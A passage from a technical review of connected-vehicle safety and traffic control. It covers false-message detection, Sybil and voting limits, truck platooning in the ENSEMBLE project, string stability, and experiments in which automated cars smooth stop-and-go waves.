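Revocation can harm honest drivers too. Once a car with a badly fitted antenna is on the list, receivers ignore everything it sends, including true reports of braking. The design has no way to undo a revocation, so the car has to go through its initial set-up again in a secure environment.

### What the detection studies found

Most of the evidence comes from simulated message logs in which researchers have labelled the false messages. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published the first public dataset of this kind, *VeReMi*. It simulates traffic in Luxembourg, where attackers made up 10% to 30% of vehicles and sent five kinds of false position. They tested four simple checks, which flagged a sender that claimed to be beyond radio range, suddenly appeared nearby, reported a speed that did not match its movement, or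 had hardly moved.

No single check worked against every attack. The range check did well against cars that broadcast a fixed or random position, except when the receiver was near the claimed position. Cars that shifted their reported position by a constant 250 metres in one direction and 150 in the other were much harder to detect. Against this attack, only 30% of the messages that the movement check flagged in dense traffic were false. Attackers made up 30% of the cars, so flagging messages at random would have done as well.

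More worryingly, the speed check flagged cars that sent true reports while braking for traffic lights. The simulated cars sent only one message a second. If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its average speed over that second is 4 metres per second higher than its final speed. The strictest limit the researchers tried was 2.5 metres per second, so a check with that limit would reject true reports of hard braking, the manoeuvre that matters most. With ten messages a second, the difference falls to 0.4 metres per second.

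Newer data sets are more demanding. According to the VeReMi project's overview, *Datasets*, a 2020 version added sensor errors and attacks on speed and timing. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) simulated the German city of Ingolstadt with 15 kinds of attack, including feigned braking, and found these harder to detect than the 2020 attacks.

Detectors have improved too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a neural network on sequences of VeReMi messages, penalising it more for missing a false message than for flagging a true one. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of false messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for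 a perfect detector.

| False information | Neural network, complete data | Neural network, 20% of values missing | XGBoost, complete data | XGBoost, 20% missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same position every time | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Position with constant offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
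| True data sent late | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

With complete data, the neural network caught the constant offsets that most of the simple checks had missed in 2018. Delayed messages remained the hardest to detect, which makes sense because everything in them was once true. The network's accuracy on these was 91%. Together with the F1 score, this limits the possible error rates. At one extreme, the network misses about three in ten delayed messages and raises no false alarms. At the other, it catches them all but wrongly flags one in nine true messages.

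In the columns with missing values, the gaps were scattered at random. An attacker can do more damage by filling such gaps with plausible numbers. When Sedar and Kalalas filled gaps with random speeds, the neural network missed between 58% and 78% of the attacks, though its overall accuracy stayed at around 90%. XGBoost, the weaker detector in most of the ordinary tests, missed at most 35% and often far fewer. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe against an attacker who has studied it.

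The high proportion of attackers in these data sets also makes detectors look more reliable than they would be in real traffic. Suppose a detector catches 95% of false messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of true ones. If a fifth of all messages are false, 98% of its alarms are correct. If one message in a thousand is false, which still seems high for real traffic, only 16% of its alarms are correct. A car surrounded by 100 others that each send ten messages a second would wrongly flag about five true messages every second. At that rate, an authority could not revoke a car's credentials on a single alarm, so it needs repeated reports, preferably from different witnesses.

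### Voting and its limits

If witnesses disagree about whether there is a car behind the van, the obvious solution is to go with the majority. It takes two true reports to outvote one false one, and *f* + 1 to outvote *f*. When few cars have the equipment to report, there may not be enough witnesses. If ten cars can see the place and each has a 10% chance of having a radio and suitable sensors, the chance that at least two can report is 26%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 99%.

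Getting all the cars to reach the same conclusion is harder than letting each one count votes for itself. In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, *n* participants can be sure of agreeing despite *f* liars only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Coping with one liar therefore takes at least four cars. Suppose there are only three, and car A tells B that it will brake but tells C that it won't. If C truthfully reports to B what it heard, B cannot know whether A or C is lying. If there is a fourth car, D, then B, C and D can tell each other what they heard from A and adopt the majority version. The honest cars then reach the same answer whichever of the four is lying.

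Signatures remove the need for the extra cars. C can forward A's signed message, which C could not have forged, and two contradictory messages with A's signature prove that A lied. If messages arrive on time, the honest cars can then agree no matter how many others lie. But they may agree on something false, because A can send every car the same signed false position.

A vote is reliable only if the receiver knows that each voter is a separate car. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants, and the SCMS's privacy protections make this easier. Each car has at least 20 certificates valid at the same time, and other cars are not supposed to be able to link them. Somebody who extracted the keys from one radio could cast 20 votes and outvote 19 honest cars. Brecht and colleagues recognised this risk, and the system limits each car to one set of certificates per period and assumes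 that secure hardware protects the keys. The linkage authorities can expose the fraud later, but too late for a receiver that has to decide within a second.

A receiver could protect itself by counting only witnesses that its own sensors confirm as separate vehicles. A laptop on a bridge would then get no votes. But this also excludes witnesses that are out of sight, which may have the best view of what is happening. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) presents a defence for shared perception that trusts no vehicle in advance. It needed an average of 2.5 extra comparisons per frame of sensor data, compared with 6.7 and 7.1 for two earlier methods, so a defence of this kind need not take much computing.

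### Acting on a doubtful message

After these checks, the receiver behind the van may still have a claim with a 49% chance of being true. It should weigh the harm each error would do rather than automatically treat a doubtful message as false. If ignoring a true warning does harm *M* and braking for a false one does harm *F*, braking is the better choice when the probability that the warning is true exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is four times *F*, the threshold is 20%, so the car should brake after one neighbour has contradicted the claim (49%) but not after two have (9%).

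The harm from a false message depends on how the car was driving before the message arrived. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres before braking. With only 12 metres to the van ahead, that driver cannot safely wait for its brake lights. With 40 metres, the driver could ignore the message and still stop in time, provided the van brakes no harder than the car can. A car that keeps the longer gap can therefore fall back on its ordinary sensors, but it loses much of that protection if it shortens the gap because it relies on radio messages. A false message that makes the car brake hard is also much more dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

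A receiving vehicle also has options between full braking and doing nothing. Easing off the accelerator for two tenths of a second barely delays the vehicle, and two more messages should arrive in that time. Requests to speed up deserve stricter treatment. A receiver that accelerated only when its own sensors showed a clear road would not have hit the stationary car in the simulation by Gaber and colleagues. Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust* that misbehaviour detection cannot deal with every threat on its own and that vehicles should assess for themselves how far to trust the data they receive.

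Brecht and colleagues assumed that messages would only warn drivers and never control the car, so they concluded that false messages could not make collisions more likely than without the system. This seems too optimistic, since a driver who brakes hard for a false warning can be hit from behind. They worried most that drivers who got too many false warnings would switch the system off, which would also stop them from warning everyone else.

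A mistaken reaction can spread even when every later message is true. In another sequence from the simulation by Gaber and colleagues, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second car started to move in response. The second car broadcast its real movement, which led a third car to accelerate. The second car had reported its speed correctly, so no plausibility check on its message would have found anything wrong.

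## Platoons of mixed makes and equipment

Brecht and colleagues assumed that V2V messages would only warn drivers, who would still do the braking. In a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other by radio as well as radar, the messages act on the brakes directly. A late, lost or false message therefore changes how hard the follower brakes, and a shorter gap leaves less time to correct the mistake.

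### Spacing and the acceleration message

Most platoons use a spacing rule with two parts:

gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance, usually a few metres, keeps the vehicles apart when they stop. The rest of the spacing is the time gap multiplied by speed. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a time gap of 0.5 seconds adds 12.5 metres and one of 1.5 seconds adds 37.5 metres.

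Adaptive cruise control (ACC) compares the actual gap with this target, then brakes or accelerates in proportion to the error and its rate of change. When the vehicle ahead starts to brake, both are still zero, so ACC does nothing. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a third term, the acceleration that the vehicle ahead sends by radio. This term may supply about 80% of the control action, according to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments*.

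Heavy vehicles respond to their brakes after a short delay, so the most useful figure for a truck to send is the acceleration its driver or control system has demanded, rather than its measured acceleration. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, 2022) includes both. The following truck acts on the demanded acceleration because it arrives first, and compares it with the measured acceleration to check that it is reliable.

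The follower should brake more gradually than the vehicle ahead, because the rule allows it a shorter gap as it slows. If the vehicle ahead brakes steadily at 3 m/s², a follower that keeps exactly to a 0.5-second time gap will be braking at 2.6 m/s² after one second. With a 1.5-second gap, it will be braking at only 1.5 m/s².

### Calculating string stability

That softening determines whether a long platoon is smooth or dangerous. To test for string stability, engineers take a disturbance, such as a speed that rises and falls every ten seconds, and divide its size in one vehicle by its size in the vehicle ahead. The line is string stable if this ratio does not exceed 1 at any frequency. The test has to cover a range of frequencies because a controller can damp quick jolts and still amplify slow waves.

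Small differences in the ratio compound quickly. At 1.1, ten followers multiply a disturbance by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a dip of 2 metres per second in the leader's speed becomes one of 5.2 at the back. At 0.9, they shrink it to about a third. The growth from 0.1 g to 0.3 g in the California PATH tests is a ratio of 1.44 for each of the three followers. If that growth continued, the tenth follower would have to brake at 3.9 g, several times what its tyres could manage.

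A longer time gap makes the ratio smaller. If a follower obeyed the spacing rule perfectly, the ratio would be 1/√(1 + (*hω*)²), where *h* is the time gap and *ω* is the frequency in radians per second. For a disturbance that repeats every ten seconds, the ratio would be 0.95 with a 0.5-second gap and 0.73 with a 1.5-second gap. After ten such followers, 62% of the disturbance would remain with the shorter gap and 4% with the longer one.

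If vehicles keep a fixed distance instead, *h* is zero and the ratio is 1 even for a perfect follower, which leaves no margin for delay. Massow and colleagues use retrofitted cars that keep a fixed distance as a queue pulls away. They note that earlier designs achieved string stability by sending each vehicle data from the platoon's leader or from several vehicles ahead. Their own cars use data from the car directly ahead because that link is considerably easier to maintain, and they accept that string stability may suffer. They also relax the fixed spacing slightly, either with a very small time gap or by an amount that depends on acceleration.

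### Losing the radio link

Jeroen Ploeg's controller has two fallback modes, so the effect of losing the radio can be measured. In their 2015 work on graceful degradation, Ploeg and colleagues calculated the shortest time gap that keeps each mode string stable. The gap calculated for CACC assumes a radio delay of 0.02 seconds.

| Mode | Acceleration of the vehicle ahead | Shortest string-stable time gap | Distance at 25 m/s |
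| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CACC | Received by radio | 0.25 s | 6 m |
| Degraded CACC | Estimated from the follower's own sensors | 1.23 s | 31 m |
| ACC | Not used | 3.16 s | 79 m |

Slow waves set the limit, and the shortest string-stable gap is √(2/*k*), where *k* is the acceleration the controller applies for each metre of error. With *k* at 0.2, this gives the ACC figure of √10, or 3.16 seconds. A larger *k* would allow a shorter gap, but the car would also react more sharply to every small error in its radar readings.

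Suppose a car is following 0.5 seconds behind another when the link drops. To be string stable in the first fallback mode, it has to widen the gap from 12.5 to 31 metres, which takes about nine seconds if it drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. If it then has to switch to plain ACC, it needs another 48 metres, which takes 24 more seconds at the same speed difference.

String stability is different from collision safety. A car on ACC at 1.5 seconds can be quite safe and still pass on a slightly larger disturbance than it received, and ACC systems on sale often amplify waves because nobody would accept a 79-metre gap in traffic. A sudden loss of radio is a more immediate danger, because the car is only 12.5 metres behind another and has just lost the signal it relied on most. A platoon can limit that danger by keeping longer gaps, but it would then give up most of the expected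 benefits.

### Trucks from seven brands

The ENSEMBLE project had to make this choice for trucks whose manufacturers compete with each other. According to Hoedemaeker's *Overview of the project*, it ran from June 2018 to March 2022 with €20 million of EU money and brought together DAF, Daimler, Iveco, MAN, Scania and the Volvo Group, which supplied both Volvo and Renault trucks. Earlier projects had mostly built the radio protocol and the speed controller as a single piece of software. That works if one company makes every truck, but these companies would not share their controllers.

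Mascalchi describes the compromise, a "white-label truck" that contains only what all the makes have in common.

| Common to every make | Left to each maker |
| --- | --- |
| Message contents and security | Antennas and sensors |
| Procedures for joining and leaving | Braking system |
| Shared facts such as the number of trucks and their top speeds | Driver's display and buttons |
| Requirements for following and braking | The algorithm that controls speed and gap |

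This division lets a Scania follow a DAF without either company revealing its controller, but it makes string stability harder to ensure. Ladino, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on Traffic Flow*, note that makers usually keep their platooning algorithms confidential and that trucks differ in load and braking capability. An engineer who doesn't know a truck's algorithm can't calculate the truck's ratio in advance and has to measure it on the road.

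The partners therefore did a lot of testing in small groups. *Operational (non-automotive grade) ITS-G5 communication, supporting the multi-brand truck* (De Jongh and van de Sluis, 2019) describes a test tool that imitated a truck over the radio, so a maker could try its software without borrowing a competitor's vehicle. De Jongh and van de Sluis also kept the code that reads and writes messages separate from everything else because the partners were still changing the message format. The project also built a shared reference design that served as a benchmark for the makers' own versions. Daimler put the design directly into its truck, according to *EU ENSEMBLE Project*. Hoedemaeker lists eight joint tests, each with two to four companies, before all six met at a Spanish test track in September 2021.

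### Joining and leaving

A signature proves that a message came from a trusted truck, but a follower also has to confirm that it came from the truck directly ahead. The procedure for joining a platoon includes this check.

1. The last truck in the platoon broadcasts that others may join. A truck driving behind it in the same lane, with ACC on and no vehicle in between, picks up the announcement.
2. The approaching truck uses the sender's satellite position and length to calculate the distance to the sender's rear bumper, and compares it with the distance its own sensors measure. If the two agree to within about 5 metres, it has found its partner. If another vehicle is driving almost level with that partner in the next lane, it waits until they separate, since either could be the sender.
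3. It sends a request, and the last truck's system accepts automatically. The driver agreed to this by switching the function on.
4. The trucks set up an encrypted link. They use a slower method that needs no shared key to get started, then a faster one with a key that the whole platoon shares.
5. The new truck closes the gap if necessary and becomes the last in line.

A driver can leave the platoon without anyone's consent by pressing a button or touching the brake pedal, and the truck signals to the others that it is leaving. If the leader leaves, the truck behind takes over as leader and the remaining trucks may have to agree on a new key. It makes sense to require consent for joining but not for leaving, because a truck that is refused entry loses very little, whereas a driver who had to wait for permission to leave could miss an exit or hit something.

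A truck with a weaker engine may be unable to keep up with its platoon, or to catch up after falling behind. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, 2022) gives the example of a leader that can reach 89.9 km/h and a follower that can reach only 85. Each truck compares its own maximum speed with the figure from the truck behind and passes the lower one forward. The lead driver sees 85 on the display and sets the speed accordingly. If a car then cuts through and leaves a large gap, the slow truck can't catch up, because the trucks ahead are also driving at 85. It therefore reports a lower maximum, say 83, so that the leader slows down until the gap has closed. At a difference of 2 km/h, closing 30 metres takes almost a minute.

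The lead driver sees only the lowest figure and does not need to know which truck sent it or why. But the display doesn't control the lead truck's speed, so if the driver ignores the request, the platoon breaks up and the slow truck continues alone.

### Why every truck kept a driver and a longer gap

ENSEMBLE originally planned gaps of 0.8 seconds, or about 18 metres at 80 km/h, with up to seven trucks in a line and a driver in each as backup. A safety analysis put this design in ASIL D, the most demanding of the car industry's four risk classes. Mascalchi explains that drivers who get used to a system that does all the braking may take more than 2 seconds to react when it fails. At 80 km/h, a truck travels 44 metres in 2 seconds.

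The partners split platooning into two functions. The Platooning Support Function, which they built, keeps a responsible driver in every truck and a minimum gap of 1.4 to 1.6 seconds, depending on the make. The Platooning Autonomous Function, which has not been built, has a driver in the first truck and full automation in the others, with gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds in dry weather. Removing the human backup allows shorter gaps because the designers no longer have to leave time for a person to notice a problem.

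The support function adds radio communication to adaptive cruise control (ACC), which was already legal and familiar. It brakes at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. If the truck ahead signals a braking demand above 4 metres per second squared, the follower starts braking within its own limit as soon as the message arrives, and warns its driver if a collision is likely. In the standard version, the truck's separate emergency braking system relies on its own sensors. A maker can integrate the two systems, but the truck must still confirm the danger with its sensors before emergency braking begins.

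To see how much the early braking helps, suppose the truck ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared from 80 km/h and stops in 41 metres. The follower starts braking at 3.5 metres per second squared 0.2 seconds later. Its driver or emergency system takes over 2 seconds after the truck ahead brakes and increases the braking to 6. The follower stops in 60 metres. If it started 33 metres behind, a 1.5-second gap, it has almost 15 metres to spare. With a 0.8-second gap, it hits the truck ahead at low speed. If the radio fails and the follower doesn't brake for the full 2 seconds, it needs 86 metres to stop and crashes with either gap.

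So the longer gap does not protect a driver who has stopped paying attention. Mascalchi's safety argument also depends on the limited braking, which is meant to stop drivers from relying on the system completely. This is plausible, but a few weeks with test drivers could hardly settle how people behave over months of driving.

When the radio works badly, the support function warns the driver and may widen the gap. If it loses too many messages from the truck ahead, it splits from the platoon and continues with adaptive cruise control at much the same distance as before.

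### Cars that cut in

Other drivers may be tempted to move into a gap of 33 metres. If a car 4.5 metres long moves into the middle of it, the truck behind is left with a gap of about 14 metres, or 0.6 seconds. The truck must then widen that gap using only its own sensors, because the radio data still comes from the truck ahead of the car.

When a car cuts into the platoon, the truck behind it slows down to restore a safe distance, and displays tell the platoon's drivers what has happened. If the car leaves before the gap has fully opened, the truck closes up and platooning continues. If the car stays, each maker decides what its truck does next. A vehicle with platooning equipment is easier to deal with. The truck behind splits from the platoon and joins that vehicle, and the new pair can then join the trucks ahead.

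The rule works because it requires nothing of the driver who cuts in. Motorway entrances are still awkward. At 80 km/h, seven 16.5-metre lorries with 1.5-second gaps stretch about 315 metres, while the acceleration lane that Ladino and colleagues simulated is only 250 metres long. A driver in that lane may have to slow down and squeeze between two lorries, or wait for the whole line to pass.

The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the EU's research results website CORDIS, recommends avoiding long platoons near entrances or widening the gaps between their vehicles. A roadside transmitter can announce zones where this applies. With the support function, drivers then have to set the wider gap themselves, or stop platooning if they can't.

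### Effects on fuel and traffic

The support function saved no fuel. CORDIS attributes this to the gap of 1.5 seconds or more, which is not much shorter than the gap trucks usually keep. The expected benefits are earlier warnings and smoother traffic. Some drivers might also follow at a greater distance, because many now drive closer to the truck ahead than the law permits.

The traffic results come from simulation. Ladino and colleagues modelled a three-lane motorway with one entrance and put a fifth of the trucks into platoons of up to seven.

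| Share of trucks in traffic | No platoons | Platoons at 1.5 s | Platoons at 1.0 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6,331 vehicles/hour | 6,233 | 6,227 |
| 30% | 6,002 vehicles/hour | 6,176 | 6,128 |

Platoons lowered capacity by about 1.5% when there were few trucks on the road and raised it by 2% to 3% when there were many. With many trucks, the longer gap did slightly better than the shorter one, contrary to the usual argument that platooning helps because shorter gaps fit more vehicles onto a road. Ladino and colleagues suggest that merging cars can find a space between trucks 1.5 seconds apart but treat a tighter platoon as one very long vehicle, so they are going slowly when they finally merge and the traffic behind them has to brake.

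These differences are small, and each figure comes from only three runs. In the 10% case only one vehicle in fifty was a platooning truck, so a change of 1.5% could easily be chance. The model's platooning trucks also never changed lanes or made room for merging drivers, which made merging harder. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the best gap depends on the place and that a platoon should be able to widen its gaps at entrances, but it is weaker evidence for any particular gain in capacity.

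### Cooperating past an unconnected car

ENSEMBLE's trucks stop cooperating when a car without a radio gets between them. The following truck could instead keep using messages from the connected vehicle ahead of that car. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, simulated automated cars that choose between three controllers. If the car directly ahead has a radio, they use CACC. If it doesn't but the car ahead of it does, they use CACCu (the *u* stands for "unconnected"). If neither has one, they use ACC.

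In CACCu, the following car receives the acceleration of the car two places ahead and predicts how the human driver in between will respond. It uses a standard model in which drivers adjust their speed to the gap and to the speed of the car in front. If the connected car ahead brakes, the following car can begin to slow before the unconnected car does. It also keeps measuring the actual gap by radar, and it corrects the prediction if the human driver reacts late or not at all. The unconnected car doesn't have to do anything new, and its driver need not know that the other two cars are cooperating.

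If a share *p* of cars have radios, the car directly ahead of a connected car has one with probability *p*. CACCu helps when that car has no radio but the next one ahead does, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). When 10% of cars have radios, CACCu should therefore raise the share of time spent cooperating from 10% to 19%. In the simulation, the share rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. The gain is greatest when about half of all cars have radios. At 60%, it was 24 percentage points, as the formula predicts.

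The cars fell slightly short at low adoption partly because they first had to identify which car was sending the radio messages. Like the trucks, they compared the satellite positions in the messages with their own radar readings. They required 34 matches in a row, which took 4.5 seconds on average. They never chose the wrong car, but they mistook about 6% of connected cars for unconnected ones. This is the safer error, because missing a connected car makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, while choosing the wrong one could cause a crash. However, real satellite errors can be larger than the 1-metre standard deviation in the simulation, and Mu and colleagues say that identifying the second car ahead still needs work.

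The 100 simulations each lasted 20 minutes and included 100 vehicles, and the leaders' movements were based on recordings from a Los Angeles motorway. Cars with CACCu showed clear gains in safety, comfort and fuel use once 10% of vehicles had radios, while cars with only CACC and ACC needed 40%. Cars with CACCu used up to about 7% less fuel than those with only CACC and ACC. The gain in comfort is less certain because the paper's summary gives an 11% reduction in acceleration, while its results section gives a 36.8% improvement.

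The choice of gap also affects these comparisons. Every controller used a gap of 1.2 seconds, so CACCu made the driving smoother without fitting more cars onto the road. By the formula √(2/*k*), the ACC in the simulation needed 2.6 seconds to be string stable. At 1.2 seconds it amplified slow waves, so any controller with a radio had plenty of room to improve on it. A comparison with ACC at a longer gap would probably show a smaller benefit, at least for comfort.

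Connected cars can also change lanes to get behind another connected car. In a simulation by Mu and colleagues with only 6% of cars connected, those cars spent about 35% of their time cooperating if they could change lanes this way, compared with less than 10% if they stayed in lane. Above 60% adoption, the extra lane changes began to disturb traffic and could cancel some of the gains. The simulated human drivers never changed lanes, so none cut in between two cooperating cars. On a real motorway some would, so cars would cooperate for shorter periods.

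### Why few trucks platoon

Fleet owners have little reason to buy the support function, the version of truck platooning that is ready to use. According to CORDIS, they have a direct business case only for the autonomous function, mainly because it saves on drivers. The support function still needs a driver in every truck and saves no fuel, and its benefits, including smoother motorway traffic, go largely to other road users.

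Finding partners is less of an obstacle than it was for the operators in the CHAUFFEUR project who refused to change their routes. CORDIS estimates that at least 15% of trucks could platoon without changing their behaviour if they used a matching service. But a service that matches trucks from different companies is useful only if their owners want to platoon.

European law on following distances, driver alertness and rest periods does not allow for the autonomous function. Its short gaps also require each truck to have current data on how hard it and the truck ahead can brake, which depends on brake temperature and wear, tyres, load and the road surface. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, the international standard for truck platooning, covers only systems that drivers continuously supervise.

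The fallback is also much worse when the following drivers are out of the loop than when platooning is only a support function. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, describes a leader followed by at most two trucks whose drivers are out of the loop. These trucks may not be able to drive on their own. If a traffic light or a car cutting in permanently separates them from the leader, they may have to stop at a parking area, on the hard shoulder or, at worst, in the lane. With a support function, the driver of a separated truck keeps driving.

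Daimler announced in January 2019 that even trucks in closer platoons had saved less fuel than it expected in its American tests, partly because they burned extra fuel catching up whenever a platoon broke apart. It saw no business case in the United States for long-distance platooning with modern, streamlined trucks.

In late 2026 truck platooning still appears to be largely confined to trials. In 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks that drive themselves without a leader. If such trucks become common, a fleet owner who wants to save on drivers will have little reason to buy a truck that can drive itself only behind a leader. Radio links could still help self-driving trucks brake earlier and travel closer together, but unlike trucks that can only follow, they could keep driving if they lost the link.

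## A few automated cars among human drivers

An automated car can change how the traffic behind it moves without sending any message, because the drivers behind have to respond to its speed and brake lights. They don't need a radio or even need to know that the car is automated. The *p*² rule for radios therefore doesn't apply, and a single car can be useful even if no other car has the same equipment, as long as its driving calms traffic.

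### A jam without an obstacle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had people drive 22 cars around a single-lane ring 230 metres long. A jam formed even though the ring had no junctions or obstacles. According to *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024), drivers amplified small variations in the speed of the cars ahead until a wave spread around the ring.

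Each car had about 10 metres of road, including its own length. When one driver eased off, the next noticed late and slowed a little more, and eventually somebody had to stop. Cars then left the front of the jam one at a time while others joined the back, so the jam moved backwards although every car was going forwards. The experiment showed that ordinary following is enough to cause a jam. It couldn't show how many motorway jams start this way, since lane changes and slip roads also cause them.

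### One controlled car on the ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment in Arizona with one car that could control its own speed. A trained driver steered it throughout. The ring was 260 metres long to allow for larger American cars, and 20 or 21 other people drove around it normally.

The controlled car's strategy was to drive at the average speed of the traffic. Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 10 metres per second and ten seconds at 4. A follower at a steady 7 metres per second covers the same distance without braking. The gap grows by 30 metres while the car ahead is fast and shrinks by 30 metres while it is slow. The drivers behind the follower see a car moving at constant speed.

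Stern and colleagues tried three versions of this strategy:

- In experiment A, a program called FollowerStopper held a target speed that the researchers chose. It slowed the car only when the gap became too short, and its threshold depended on how fast the gap was closing. At equal speeds it began to intervene at 6 metres, but at 15 metres if the car was closing at 3 metres per second.
- In experiment B, a trained human driver did the same job without automation. An observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap, and the driver held 14 and later 16 miles per hour unless safety required less.
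- In experiment C, the car calculated its own target from its average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. It added up to 1 metre per second if the gap ahead grew beyond 7 metres, and matched the speed of the car ahead if the gap became very short.

| Experiment | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: FollowerStopper, 21 cars | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
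| B: trained human, 21 cars | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C: target from own average, 22 cars | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

Speed variation here is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds. Throughput is the number of cars passing a point each hour. On a ring with a fixed number of cars, it can rise only if the average speed does. In experiment A, the average speed rose from about 6.3 to 7.2 metres per second.

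In experiment B, a human driver with a speedometer and one instruction halved the speed variation. The benefit therefore came more from the driving strategy than from automation, though automation did make the strategy easier to follow precisely.

FollowerStopper's performance depended heavily on its target speed, and 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 6.5 it weakened the wave, but throughput was slightly lower than without control. At 8 the car kept catching up with the traffic ahead and the wave came back. Experiment C is closer to what a car could do alone on a road, because nobody outside the car had to supply the target speed, but it was the only experiment in which throughput fell.

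The evidence that one car can smooth the flow is strong, since waves returned in both experiments A and B after the special driving stopped. The evidence that it increases throughput is weaker. The percentages compare the first period with a wave to the best controlled period, and when the researchers returned to 7.5 metres per second later in experiment A, throughput was only 6% higher than in the first wave. Throughput was highest in the period after they switched the controller off, before the new wave had much effect. In experiment C, traffic also moved faster before the first wave than under control.

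The instructions to the other drivers probably enlarged the effect. Stern and colleagues told them to put "an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened. This kept the drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, which made the controlled car's effect easier to isolate. But drivers who leave more room might have produced a milder jam to begin with.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

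On a motorway, other drivers can change lanes, and a wave that has passed the controlled car doesn't come round again. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities, carmakers and other partners, tested the idea there from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. Its 100 cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 276 cameras recorded the surrounding traffic. Each car had a driver who steered and could take over.

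*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), the main article on the test, describes a two-layer control system. A central speed planner combined live traffic data with reports from the controlled cars and sent each of those cars a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in the car then overrode the factory adaptive cruise control (ACC), using the car's existing sensors. The people driving behind the controlled cars received no messages.

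The local controller was necessary partly because the planner's commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late. The data gave average speeds for stretches of road roughly 800 metres long. In three minutes, a wave moving backwards at 5 metres per second would travel 900 metres, so a car that relied on the planner alone could slow down for a wave that had already passed.

The controlled cars made up a smaller share of traffic than on the ring, where one car in 21, or almost 5%, was controlled. Ameli and colleagues estimated the share from how often each car could drive the test section. A car that needs 42 minutes for a full loop drives the section 1.43 times an hour, so 100 cars make 143 passes. If each of the three lanes the cars used carried 1,800 vehicles an hour, the controlled cars would be about 2.6% of the traffic. Published figures are similar. The researchers expected 1%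 to 3%, and *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, gives a local share "upwards of 2%".

Raising the share of controlled cars was difficult because the experiment itself could have caused congestion. On the first route the team considered, the cars would have added 176 left turns an hour at a traffic light that handled 355, so the team split them between two overlapping routes.

### What the cameras measured

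The clearest road measurement, of one car and one traffic wave, comes from *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a Toyota RAV4 that drove through the test section on 16 November. The car's controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first brought the car towards its target speed, the second was based on a prediction of what the car ahead would do, and the third kept the car slow enough to stop if the car ahead braked as hard as it could.

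Suppose the car ahead is 30 metres away and driving at 10 metres per second, both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the controller keeps 5 metres in reserve. The car ahead would stop in 8.3 metres, so the follower has 30 + 8.3 − 5 = 33.3 metres in which to stop. If the follower brakes without delay, its highest safe speed is √(2 × 6 × 33.3), or 20 metres per second. The controller can therefore let the gap change a good deal before the safety limit forces it to slow down.

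The car had fallbacks for two kinds of missing information. Without data from the planner, it estimated a target from the recent average speed of the car ahead. Losing the radar signal, which happened several times, was harder to handle. If the controller kept using the last speed it had measured, the car could fall so far behind that its radar would never detect the car ahead again. Hayat and colleagues therefore had the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap, so that the car sped up until the radar detected something. Such a fallback needs a reliable way to tell a lost signal from an empty road.

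Within 400 metres behind the car, the variance of speeds was 52% lower than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation, which Stern and colleagues used, was 31% lower, compared with reductions of 49.5% to 80.8% on the ring. The effect faded with distance.

| Cars included behind the controlled car | Speed variance compared with 1,400 m ahead |
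| --- | --- |
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the controlled car. At one vehicle every 20 metres, that distance holds 30 vehicles, so roughly one car in 30, or about 3%, would need to be controlled to keep the whole lane smooth. At 1%, most drivers would be too far behind the nearest controlled car to benefit.

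The measurement is good evidence of a local effect, because the cameras tracked every car and recorded the wave passing through a lane without a controlled car. But traffic ahead of a car and traffic behind it can differ for other reasons, and one wave isn't enough to measure how much. Hayat and colleagues did not measure fuel use or throughput. The controlled car also had to slow down when it reached the most congested part of the wave, so it reduced the jam but did not remove it.

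### What the simulations add

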